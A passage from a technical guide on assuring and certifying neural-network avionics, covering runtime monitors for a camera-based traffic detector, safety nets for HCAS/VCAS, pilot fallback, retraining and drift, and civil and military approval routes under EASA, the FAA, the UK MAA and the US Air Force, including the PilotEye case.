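| Detector misses the aircraft | 200 | 200 |
| Monitor gives no warning | 100 | 100 |
| Both fail | 20 | 100 |
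| Unannounced misses, as a share of all conflicts | about 0.07% | about 0.15% |

In the last column, the monitor catches only half of the encounters the detector misses, and the design fails. This is a common-cause failure, in which one circumstance defeats two protections at once. Thin haze could cause this. It spreads the sunlight, so the picture isn't bright enough to trigger the monitor, but it also removes the contrast the detector needs.

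The monitor has to catch about 75% of the detector's misses in glare to stay within the limit, so testers should judge it on those misses alone. If it gave a warning on all of eleven such misses, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 75%. Collecting eleven misses would take about 55 glare encounters.

A monitor that calculates the sun's direction from the clock, position and heading would not have the camera's problem with haze, but it would give a warning even when cloud hides the sun. Independent monitors often give more false alarms, which can make them useless.

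Suppose the monitor gives a false warning in 1% of all 30-second periods in ordinary light, or 1.2 times an hour. Conflicts occur once per 100 hours, and only 0.18% of them are missed by the detector in glare and flagged by the monitor, so a correct warning comes only about once in 56,000 hours. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If they failed to act on half of the correct ones, another 0.09% of conflicts would go unresolved, bringing the total back up to about 0.16%.

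The system could wait for several seconds of glare before warning the pilot, which would reduce false alarms but leave the pilot less time to react. It should keep the detector's alerts working during a warning. If the monitor and detector fail independently, the monitor would warn in 720 of the 800 glare encounters that the detector gets right, and switching the detector off during warnings would lose those 720 alerts. For a display that could mislead the crew, such as a runway outline, removing the output may be safer.

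The runway researchers measure these effects separately, as safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. For the traffic detector with independent failures, the safety gain is 0.18 percentage points and the residual hazard is 0.07% of conflicts. The availability cost depends on what the system does during a warning. A buyer should ask for all three measures, since a monitor that warns constantly would look excellent on safety gain alone.

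### Backing a network with a lookup table

Engineers can protect a system much more strongly when they already have a table of right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified collision-avoidance systems that give horizontal and vertical advice. Each has a table of the best advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters. The researchers trained networks to imitate the tables, ran them at every grid point, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. These stored corrections are the safety net. In use, the system rounds an encounter to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advice for that point if there is any, or the network's advice if there isn't.

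| System | Networks | Grid points | Correct without the safety net | Total size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCAS | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

With the safety net, the advice agreed with the tables at every grid point. Each answer took less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, and the real collision-avoidance system updates its advice only about once a second. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the combined system would be just as correct.

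The guarantee covers only the grid points. The HCAS grid has bearings 9° apart, so the system treats an aircraft at 4° as if it were straight ahead, whereas the original tables interpolate between the values at neighbouring points. Damour and colleagues had earlier verified whole regions between grid values, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds. Neither method can correct a mistake in the table.

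The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB for the real collision-avoidance system, which covers far more situations. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second. Since the safety net gives only one piece of advice per grid point, a plain list with one byte per point would give the same advice without a network, using about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS.

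Compression could be worthwhile at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. They have not shown how accurate a network would be on a table of that size, and they present their results as a demonstration of the method.

A safety net would not work for the traffic detector, because nobody can list every picture of the sky with its right answer.

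### Whether a pilot is a credible fallback

ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. The traffic detector already relies on the pilot to do this, since its alerts have no effect unless the pilot responds.

Suppose the detector finds another aircraft 3 kilometres away, closing at 120 metres a second. The pilot has 25 seconds to avoid a collision. If confirming the detection takes 2 seconds, spotting the aircraft and choosing a manoeuvre takes 10, and moving clear takes 6, then 7 seconds remain. At a closing speed of 170 metres a second, the pilot has less than 18 seconds, so the same response would be too late.

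A glare warning is harder to act on because the pilot can't tell from it whether another aircraft is there or where to look. The sun that blinds the camera also dazzles the pilot, so the detector and the pilot share a common cause of failure. Turning until the sun is out of view or asking air traffic control about nearby aircraft would be a better fallback than telling the pilot to look harder, but the warning would have to come early enough for the pilot to do so.

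The evidence for pilots as a fallback comes mostly from designs and test flying. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a proposed autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A conventional recovery function protects the aircraft first, and the pilot can then disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. They also describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, in which a safety pilot stepped in whenever the adaptive controls went wrong. They don't report how quickly or how often the pilots recovered, and they leave the special needs of piloted aircraft to later work.

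A safety pilot on a test flight expects trouble and may have little else to do. In ordinary service, a pilot might fly for a whole career without meeting a conflict that the detector misses in glare. Long periods without failures encourage over-reliance and give the pilot no practice in handling them. The Ministry of Defence therefore calls for training in a wide range of scenarios, including edge cases that force crews back to older ways of working. This training should help pilots judge when to trust the system, but a safety case still needs measurements from crews who have used it for months and are not expecting the warning.

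Pilots are a more credible fallback when the failure is obvious and they already practise the response. If the runway outline disappears at 500 feet, the crew can abandon the landing and climb away without having to work out what the camera got wrong.

### Logging and drift in service

Even if a detector's model is frozen, its performance can drift as lenses get dirty, cameras age or aircraft move to new routes. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the AI's performance and whether the operating environment stays within the ODD.

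Counting misses won't reveal drift quickly. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year has about 1,000 conflicts. At a rate of 0.07%, it would have 0.7 unannounced misses a year, or 1.4 if the rate doubled. A few years' records would contain too few misses to distinguish the two rates.

Monitor warnings are much more frequent. At 1.2 an hour, one aircraft would log about 1,200 in 1,000 hours. If dirt on the lens raised the rate to 1.5 an hour, the aircraft would log about 1,500, far more than chance would explain if the warnings were independent. The operator can use an unusual number of warnings to decide which aircraft to inspect, although it doesn't prove that the detector has become worse.

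The log should record the pictures around each warning, the monitor's measurements and the software version. It should also include pictures from periods without warnings, or it will contain only the failures that the monitor caught. Operators could save a random sample of these, along with the pictures from every encounter in which the radio receiver picked up a nearby aircraft. Comparing the detector's output with the receiver's record would reveal some of the misses that triggered no warning, though only for aircraft that broadcast their position.

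A confirmed failure on one aircraft affects the whole fleet, so operators should report it to the developer and the risk owner immediately. The risk owner can then restrict the detector's use, for example when the sun is low, while the developer looks for a fix.

### What to test again after a change

| Change | What it can affect | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New training data | Any behaviour, because all the weights can change | Every condition in the old tests, plus new encounters; all proofs; how many of the new model's misses the monitor catches |
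| New camera or lens | Sharpness, colour, exposure and the pattern of glare | Whether the old training data are still relevant; miss rates on pictures from the new camera; the input monitor's limits |
| New processor or compiler | Rounding and speed | Old and new outputs on the same stored pictures, especially close decisions; the longest delay from camera to alert |

Besides the tests after retraining, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse any difference in computing hardware or inputs when AI moves to another system. They must also demonstrate satisfactory performance again after a substantial change, such as a new processor. A safety net can be fully rechecked quickly. At the speed measured on a desktop processor, checking all 36.5 million VCAS grid points would take about half an hour, though an aircraft's computer would probably be slower.

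ASTM claims that runtime assurance lets developers upgrade the supervised function with little change to the original approval. This is reasonable for the survey drone, whose altimeter and recovery function don't depend on the network. It is much less convincing for the traffic detector, because the safety case depends on how often the monitor catches the detector's misses, and a new detector may miss different aircraft. A monitor based on the old network's internal values would also need new limits, because the same values may mean something else after retraining.

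Retraining can make a model lose old abilities because the same weights serve many tasks. Suppose a tiny detector calculates

score = contrast − brightness

and raises an alert if the score is positive. An aircraft in glare has a contrast of 1 and a brightness of 3, so the score is −2 and the detector misses it. A bright cloud with a contrast of 0 and a brightness of 2 also scores −2, and the detector correctly stays silent.

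The developers retrain it on the aircraft in glare alone. One training step adds half of each input value to the corresponding weight, which gives

score = 1.5 × contrast + 0.5 × brightness.

The aircraft now scores 3 and the cloud scores 1, so both trigger an alert. The training step used only the aircraft, so nothing preserved the right answer for the cloud. Engineers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

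Training on both examples together could have produced

score = 4 × contrast − brightness,

which gives 1 for the aircraft and −2 for the cloud. Developers should therefore keep the old training data and mix them with the new. Even then, a larger network may have to give up some accuracy in one condition to gain it in another, as TaxiNet did when its developers concentrated on the runway crossing.

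## Obtaining civil approval

Tests, proofs and monitors are expensive, so before starting, a developer needs to know which of them an airworthiness authority will accept. Neither EASA nor the FAA has a general rule in force for machine learning on aircraft, and both make agreements project by project. EASA bases these agreements on long provisional guidance, while the FAA bases them on a short roadmap and what it learns from each applicant.

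### Classifying the system in Europe

A European applicant first works out the system's AI level, which describes how the system and a person share the work. EASA sets out four levels in a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. At Level 0, the AI gathers or analyses information without a link to decisions. At Level 1, it supports a person's analysis or decisions. At Level 2, it decides or acts by itself while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

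The traffic detector is at Level 1 if it only alerts the pilot. It would be at Level 2 if it could also turn the aircraft under the pilot's supervision, and at Level 3 if the aircraft avoided traffic without human supervision.

The applicant also needs a safety assessment, which sets the assurance level, because the AI level doesn't measure how dangerous an error would be. For example, a display that draws a runway outline is also at Level 1, but an error in the outline could cause a fatal crash in poor visibility. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only in items that need assurance level C or lower, and only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples and freeze it before flight.

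This limit could exclude the traffic detector from large aeroplanes. Cima and colleagues rated an unannounced miss as hazardous when another aircraft is a threat, and a hazardous failure normally requires level B. EASA does not allow a lower level on the ground that the network is only a small part of a larger system. The applicant can either make the crew less dependent on the detector, so that a miss has less severe effects, or begin with light aircraft, for which authorities generally require less.

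### Agreeing on the evidence early

For a novel design, EASA can add a special condition to the certification basis or open a Certification Review Item (CRI), a project document that records a difficult point and how the applicant will resolve it. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks before either side discusses the detailed route to approval. In these talks the applicant describes the intended function and its limits, the human role, the data sources, the evidence and the plans for in-service monitoring.

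For the traffic detector, the two sides should also agree in the talks how to count staged encounters. If EASA counts each day's flying as one trial, 150 days without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below 2%, not that it is below 0.1%. They should also agree how many misses the test permits, whether simulated encounters count and how much testing a retrained model needs.

### The W-shaped process

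Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the aircraft. For a trained network, nobody can write the lowest part of the left arm. EASA therefore adds a second V for data and learning, which makes a W. For the traffic detector, the path has six steps:

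1. Engineers write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the model together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They include the ODD and the highest acceptable miss rate.
2. They collect and label the data, check them against the ODD and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train several models, choose one and freeze it.
4. They verify the frozen model on the test set. This is the peak in the middle of the W.
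5. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves the same way.
6. They test the constituent inside the complete detector and then in the aircraft, against the requirements from step 1.

Checking the model midway, at step 4, makes later failures easier to trace. If the model passes but the detector then misses aircraft in flight, the engineers can look first at the conversion, the camera and the differences between the test data and real flying.

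EASA sets numbered objectives for this path. The table lists the main ones, with examples of evidence that would support each for the traffic detector.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | Evidence for the traffic detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data (DM-07, DM-08) | The datasets meet written requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling | Counts of encounters across the ODD; an independent relabelling of a sample |
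| Performance (LM-02, LM-05) | The model meets suitable measures on independent data | Misses per conflict and false alerts per hour, with separate results for glare |
| Training tools (LM-03) | The tools are identified, and qualified if the applicant relies on them for assurance | A record of software versions and settings |
| Generalisation (LM-04) | A numerical bound limits how much worse the model may do on new data | An upper limit on the miss rate from new encounters |
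| Stability | Small changes to the training data or to an input have small effects | Ten retrained models compared; alerts compared after slight changes to the pictures |
| Robustness | The model responds acceptably in adverse conditions | Graded blur, fog and glare; sensor faults; encounters just outside the ODD |
| Conversion (LM-06) | Changes made for the aircraft's computer have not degraded the model | Both versions run on the same recordings, including close decisions |

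The generalisation objective is the hardest to meet as worded. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing. For a large neural network that processes camera images, applicants will have to rely almost entirely on testing, because the theoretical bounds in MLEAP provided no guarantee for such a model.

EASA also requires two kinds of explanation. Engineers and auditors need to be able to investigate why the model behaves as it does, and pilots need outputs they can understand and use in time. For example, an alert that gives the other aircraft's direction is more useful to a pilot than a warning tone alone, because it shows the pilot where to look. When nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, as is normal for a large network, EASA expects extra safety measures, such as the monitors and limits used in runtime assurance. The system must also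 record enough data for accident investigations and continued safety assessment in service.

### What binds a European applicant

These objectives come from a concept paper and are not binding. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA states that they are not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following them does not guarantee approval. They affect a project when EASA refers to them in a certification review item (CRI) or bases a special condition on them. The binding requirements are those in the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, and in the project's certification basis.

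The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will add to these requirements indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These apply directly to products such as toys and medical devices. For civil aviation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the Act relies on the sector's own legislation to incorporate them, and Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation for this purpose. The maker of a cockpit detector should therefore expect to meet the Act mainly through EASA's rules.

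EASA proposed the first of those rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. The specifications are general, so an avionics company can't yet learn from them how they fit into the rules for aircraft design. A second proposal is meant to write them into the rules for each branch of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

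Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded and that the second proposal was still to come. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show the phase of EASA's work that includes this rulemaking lasting until 2027, so the rulemaking could be delayed somewhat, but not by several years, and still finish before those obligations apply.

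Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems and two more techniques: symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores for its actions.

Reinforcement learning will need more than small changes to the objectives in the table. The model's own actions determine which situations it encounters during training, so there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to compare with the ODD. Until EASA issues a final version, an applicant should treat the draft as an indication of the direction of the agency's thinking, and should get written agreement for any use of it on the project.

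### The unpublished industry standard

EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is trying to write an equivalent for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

Its life cycle is also W-shaped. One group of processes covers the machine-learning constituent's requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation and verification. Validation means checking that the requirements are right, and verification means checking that the data and the model meet them. Developers then implement the design under the existing software and hardware standards, which stay unchanged. Before doing so, they have to establish that the trained model will keep its performance on the planned computer. They check this again after integration, because testing the items separately cannot establish it.

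According to August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the standard covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C for aircraft and the corresponding levels for air traffic systems on the ground. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. Within that limit, the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what records the developer must produce. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that there was no agreement on what to require at levels A and B.

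The first issue of the standard also leaves out human factors and information security. The omission of human factors is a serious gap for the traffic detector, because its benefit depends on whether pilots keep looking out of the window, and an applicant could satisfy every objective without testing that.

The committee had not published the standard by late October 2026, when EUROCAE's website listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December. The target had been the end of 2025 on an earlier version of the page, and June 2026 in the August 2025 slides. Some delay is unsurprising, since the first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. But the delay causes trouble for EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

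### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA started from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these clearly don't work, to begin with low-risk functions and to build on industry standards. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that designers and developers remain responsible. For new methods, the FAA uses issue papers, which play much the same role as CRIs in Europe.

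Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins did this. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function needs only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its ODD, the data and training procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such a network can comply and applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the full requirements for level D, even though it was only a component. Level D is the highest level at which the published record shows an agreed method for a specific neural network with both an approved FAA issue paper and a detailed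 public account.

The agreement is little evidence that the method would be accepted at higher levels, because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements and so Collins did not have to solve the hardest problem. The agreement also covers a method rather than a product, and the paper doesn't report that the function has entered service.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to write requirements: precision against the modelling data, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD), expected error in use, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. The applicant must show that the deployed system meets these requirements. This approach focuses on the finished model, but the definitions could allow a brittle model to pass. The FAA uses "unintended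 behaviour" for outputs outside the ODD. If the ODD includes glare, a missed detection in glare would therefore count as expected error, and good results in ordinary light could hide it. An applicant should state the expected error for each important condition.

| | EASA | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | General objectives, then applications | Applications, then general guidance |
| Project agreement | CRI or special condition | Issue paper or special condition |
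| Main emphasis | Control of data, learning and verification, with measured results | Measured properties of the deployed model |
| First uses | Levels 1 and 2; nothing above assurance level C | Low-risk functions, such as level D advice |
| General rules | Proposed in 2025, not final in September 2026 | None specific to machine learning; existing rules apply |

EASA's route gives a newcomer a better idea of what to prepare. The FAA's approach lets a simple project proceed without waiting for a complete framework, but other applicants may not learn from it. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed papers on common uses, and that applicants prepare for whichever requirements are stricter in the meantime. According to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), the authorities agreed at their June 2026 conference to harmonise approval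 routes for advanced technologies, but the announcement did not include a common standard for machine learning.

Other methods start from an argument about the product instead of a list of activities. AMLAS, from the University of York, guides developers in building a safety case for a machine-learning component, and the ED-324 committee drew on it. Overarching Properties came from work by the FAA, NASA and industry. It requires the applicant to argue that the defined behaviour is what people need, that the product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The last claim is very hard to support for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that produce the wanted behaviour from the rest. These methods make such gaps in the evidence easier to see, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

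### PilotEye

PilotEye, a real counterpart to the imaginary traffic detector in these examples, has been in the approval process since 2021. It uses cameras to find other aircraft and warn the pilot. It began as a joint product of Daedalean, a Swiss company that supplied the neural networks, and Avidyne, an American avionics maker. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* describes it as an addition to existing traffic systems, able to also spot birds, parachutes, and gliders that don't broadcast their position. The networks are frozen, and the pilot still decides what to do. Performance falls as visibility gets worse.

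According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the work at the same time. An old Daedalean roadmap records an FAA issue paper and an EASA CRI in April 2022, so the authorities took only about four months to set out the first project-specific terms.

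Approval has taken much longer than the company expected. The roadmap gave 2023 as the target for the traffic detector at level C, and Avidyne reportedly had the same target (Hughes, 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*). The expected date later moved to early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*). In August 2025 Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was aiming for the end of that year (interview in Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*). EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said that an AI traffic detector, possibly this one, could be certified early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

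No public report of an approval had appeared by early December 2026. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that the authorities had completed two of four audits, and AOPA expected the third to start that summer. Authorities normally audit the plans first, then the development work, the verification and the final evidence. If they kept to that order, the two completed audits came before the main review of whether the tests were good enough. Nothing published shows how the later audits went.

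Destinus (2026), which makes uncrewed aircraft for civil and military use, completed its purchase of Daedalean on 5 January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs and promised to continue the company's civil work. Before the sale, Gouverneur had described uncrewed and uncertified military aircraft as good places to test the technology. A company that can sell its technology for such aircraft has less reason to seek civil approval quickly.

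In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected a system that warns crews of a likely runway overrun to be certified before traffic-detection systems such as PilotEye.

The project shows that both authorities are willing to examine a neural network at level C and can work together on the same application. It does not yet show that the method leads to approval. Even approval would be weak evidence for more critical functions, because a pilot who gets no alert may still see the other aircraft. Daedalean's roadmap included an upgrade to level B by 2024 for an emergency landing system that controls the aircraft directly. Such a system might fly when the pilot is incapacitated, so nobody would be able to correct it.

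Flight hours alone don't provide enough evidence. The SourceHere listing for Ailumina Vista, the helicopter version, reports more than 1,200 hours of test flights. At the hypothetical detector's rate of one conflict per 100 hours, that would include about 12 conflicts, and detecting all 12 would show only that the miss rate is below about 22%. Staged encounters and simulation can add a great deal of evidence, but a buyer would need to see those results.

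Daedalean also helped to write the method the authorities are using to judge its product. EASA and Daedalean ran two joint projects on assurance for neural networks between 2019 and 2021, and the company's staff say they helped EASA develop the W-shaped process. EASA had good reason to learn from people who were building such a system, but success by the company that shaped the method would be less convincing than success by an unrelated applicant with a different kind of model.

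### Whether the process proves safety

The FAA objects that ED-324 emphasises how developers work more than what the deployed model does, and this objection applies to much of Europe's approach as well. Littlewood and Strigini raised much the same objection to the approval of conventional software. A team could document every training run, keep its datasets separate and meet all its data requirements, but still produce a detector that misses one aircraft in five in glare because nobody listed the sun's direction in the ODD.

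EASA's defenders can answer that its objectives also require results, including performance on independent data and a bound on generalisation. That answer holds at level C because, with a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 conflicts, the detector's developers can test the claim directly in about 3,000 encounters. They then need process evidence only to show that those encounters resemble real flying and that the tested model is the one in the aircraft.

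At level B, the same test would take about 300,000 encounters, so most of the confidence in the detector would have to come from the process. There is no record of approved systems to show how much confidence that process deserves. Limiting this kind of detector to level C is therefore sensible.

EASA also relies on safety assessment after a system enters service, but a fleet encounters too few conflicts for that assessment to make up for weak testing beforehand.

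### Whether the process blocks useful systems

Delaying approval also carries risk. Suppose 1,000 light aircraft each fly 100 hours a year and meet one conflict per 100 hours. Pilots who miss 2% of conflicts would miss 20 a year. A detector that independently missed 5% would catch 19 of those, so each year of delay would leave 19 more conflicts unnoticed. Most would pass without a collision, but even a detector that missed far more than 1 conflict in 1,000 would clearly help.

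This is a strong argument for equipment that only adds to what the pilot already does. Over-reliance on the equipment would weaken it, but if pilots' misses are independent of the equipment's, pilots would have to miss 40% of conflicts themselves to cancel the benefit. Trials with crews used to the system would settle the matter better than more documents about the training data.

EASA accepts that some AI applications can reduce existing risks, and says assurance effort should match both the risk and the reliance placed on the system. It also insists that AI must not lower the safety expected of aviation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and AI to meet the same certification standards as other systems. A detector that only gives alerts already meets the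 first demand, because humans still make the decisions. The second would be hard to meet if it meant the same kinds of evidence, since no network has traceable low-level requirements, but reasonable if it meant the same level of safety.

PilotEye's five years don't show that regulation was the obstacle. The authorities agreed the first terms quickly, most of the missed dates came from the companies, and nobody has published the reasons for the delay. Collins got its method approved by choosing a function that was useful even at level D. Developers with similar functions can now take that route, but neither Europe nor the United States has an agreed route for those who need level B.

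## Obtaining military approval

Armed forces mostly approve their own aircraft, so a military developer needs approval from a military airworthiness authority rather than the FAA or EASA. Britain's authority has written the reliability principle from defence AI policy into its airworthiness guidance. The US Air Force's advisory on learned functions doesn't mention the Pentagon's AI principles. It treats the problem as a lack of software evidence, which programmes must make up for with protective design and tailored requirements.

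### The British notice

The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates British military flying, addresses AI in its 2025 notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN/2025/04). The notice covers safety-related systems that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. Developers should show that they have taken account of all five of the Ministry of Defence's AI principles, but the MAA considers reliability particularly relevant to air safety. Developers must therefore define performance targets for the AI in its operating context, and demonstrate that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

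This wording comes almost unchanged from JSP 936, as does the option of arguing that a system is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. The MAA doesn't set the confidence level, but raising it takes much less extra testing than meeting a stricter target. Going from 95% to 99% confidence would lengthen the traffic detector's test from 2,995 encounters without a miss to 4,603, whereas tightening the limit from 1 miss in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would lengthen it to about 30,000. An applicant who doesn't know what the MAA will want could plan for 99% from the start.

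For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, the counterpart of EASA's CRI, and get the MAA to agree to it. The MAA suggests drawing on EASA's guidance, AMLAS, the unfinished ED-324 and a set of objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group. It requires none of them, so the applicant and the MAA use the review item to agree on which evidence will count.

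The MAA recommends that early projects use methods such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, then freeze the model and use it only within a defined ODD. It also wants designers to make safety less dependent on the AI, for example by adding safety monitors built by conventional methods. The lack of low-level requirements creates risks that are hard to quantify, and the MAA concedes that it can't yet prescribe a solution without such protective design. Adaptive systems in safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges".

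An applicant who can't show compliance, because no suitable standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable, still has to make the case for safety. The evidence comes from trials, tests and analysis, and from monitoring in service for signs that the system is unsafe. The MAA warns that nobody can test every foreseeable condition and that testing is no substitute for careful development. The applicant therefore has to acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously, and has to limit the consequences if it does.

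The safety case also has to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk. If the traffic detector missed 2 of 10,000 staged encounters, the best estimate would be 1 miss in 5,000. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400, and even that range assumes the encounters were independent and resembled those in service.

The previous notice, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), was much less detailed. It described AI as "inherently non-deterministic", which is wrong for a frozen network. It said specific standards would follow "in due course" but offered no formal way to agree on a method in the meantime. The 2025 notice drops the blanket description, adds the review item and covers uncrewed aircraft and air traffic equipment.

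The MAA's 2025 notice is worse than its 2024 requirements in one respect, because it doesn't mention robustness and only recommends protective design. In 2024 the MAA required developers to demonstrate "reliability and robustness, including fail-safe modes". JSP 936 still requires robustness, but a team working from the notice alone could set a target inside the ODD and never test how the model responds to low sun outside it. The applicant should write tests outside the ODD into the review item.

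### The American advisory

American military engineers draw up a certification basis for each aircraft by selecting criteria from the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516). The handbook is only guidance, so a criterion applies to an aircraft only if the engineers include it in that basis. Section 15 of the handbook covers computer systems and software.

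The U.S. Air Force's airworthiness office warns in its advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (AA-22-02, 2022) that learned functions typically don't meet all the verification expectations in section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C, the 2014 edition of the airworthiness handbook. They can be non-deterministic, and ordinary software tests and analysis may not verify them well enough. Programmes that use them for safety-critical functions may therefore need special architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance. The office asks programmes to consult its experts early.

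The advisory doesn't specify which criteria a programme may change or what should replace them. For a learned autopilot, engineers might replace a criterion that requires verifying all of the network's behaviour with one that requires showing that a conventional monitor and recovery function can save the aircraft from any command the network can give. This is much easier to verify, but the approach works only where the monitor can recognise the danger without relying on the network.

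The advisory still appears to be current. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a consultancy's list of public Air Force documents, still included it in February 2026, and judging by their titles, none of the nine newer entries was about AI. A new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on 29 May 2026. It separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations, according to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). The advisory applies to every edition of the handbook, including this one.

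A year earlier, in *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), the same consultancy expected the new edition to drop most criteria about how developers work and to give each standard a measurable target. It also expected existing contracts to stay with the old edition. If section 15 follows that pattern, a learned function will fail fewer criteria for lack of conventional paperwork, but its developers will need stronger measurements of what it does.

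AA-22-02 applies only to Air Force aircraft, including those of the Air National Guard and the Reserve. The Army and Navy have their own airworthiness authorities. The Army's normally approves flight through an "airworthiness release", and the Navy's through a "flight clearance". The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) covers all the services and requires an approval before flight and an airworthiness organisation independent of the programme buying the aircraft. An Army or Navy team can use AA-22-02 to anticipate difficulties, but has to agree with its own authority on how to resolve them.

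### Certificates, flight releases and accepted risk

The Air Force has two kinds of approval. The table is based on the 2022 airworthiness instruction, as amended by the Department of the Air Force (2024). A revised instruction came out in June 2025, so programme staff should check the current wording.

| | Military Type Certificate | Military Flight Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the design | Substantially complies with its certification basis | Carries more risk than a mature aircraft |
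| Typical use | Regular service | Temporary activity, such as a flight test |
| Duration | Up to the design's service life limit | A fixed period suited to the activity |
| Serious or high risks | Count as evidence against the certificate, though the authority can still issue it | Possible once the right official has accepted them |

A learned function that does not meet some of the criteria in section 15 may still receive either approval. The programme's chief engineer lists each unmet criterion, identifies the hazard it could cause and rates the risk, and independent experts check the ratings. The programme manager has to remove the hazard or get the appropriate official to accept the remaining risk in writing. If a monitor reduces the risk of the learned autopilot from high to medium, the aircraft could qualify for a full certificate.

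Different people assess and accept the risk. The service's technical airworthiness authority, a senior engineer, reviews serious and high risks before anyone accepts them, and the commander of Air Force Materiel Command also reviews the high ones. An official in the chain responsible for buying the aircraft must then accept the risk. That official's level depends on the programme and the risk. The technical authority issues the approval only after the official has accepted the risk.

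In 2024 the Air Force cut the number of risk-acceptance decisions. On the largest programmes, the top acquisition official now accepts the high risks inherent in the design once, before the first flight. The test organisation manages the risks of testing. Airworthiness assessments continue, but are meant to "inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign". The programme must report any new high risk immediately.

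Risk acceptance suits a design that changes gradually. Retraining can change all of a network's behaviour at once, so a risk assessment accepted for one version may be wrong for the next. Before the first flight, a programme should agree which tests to repeat after retraining and which results would reopen the decision to accept the risk.

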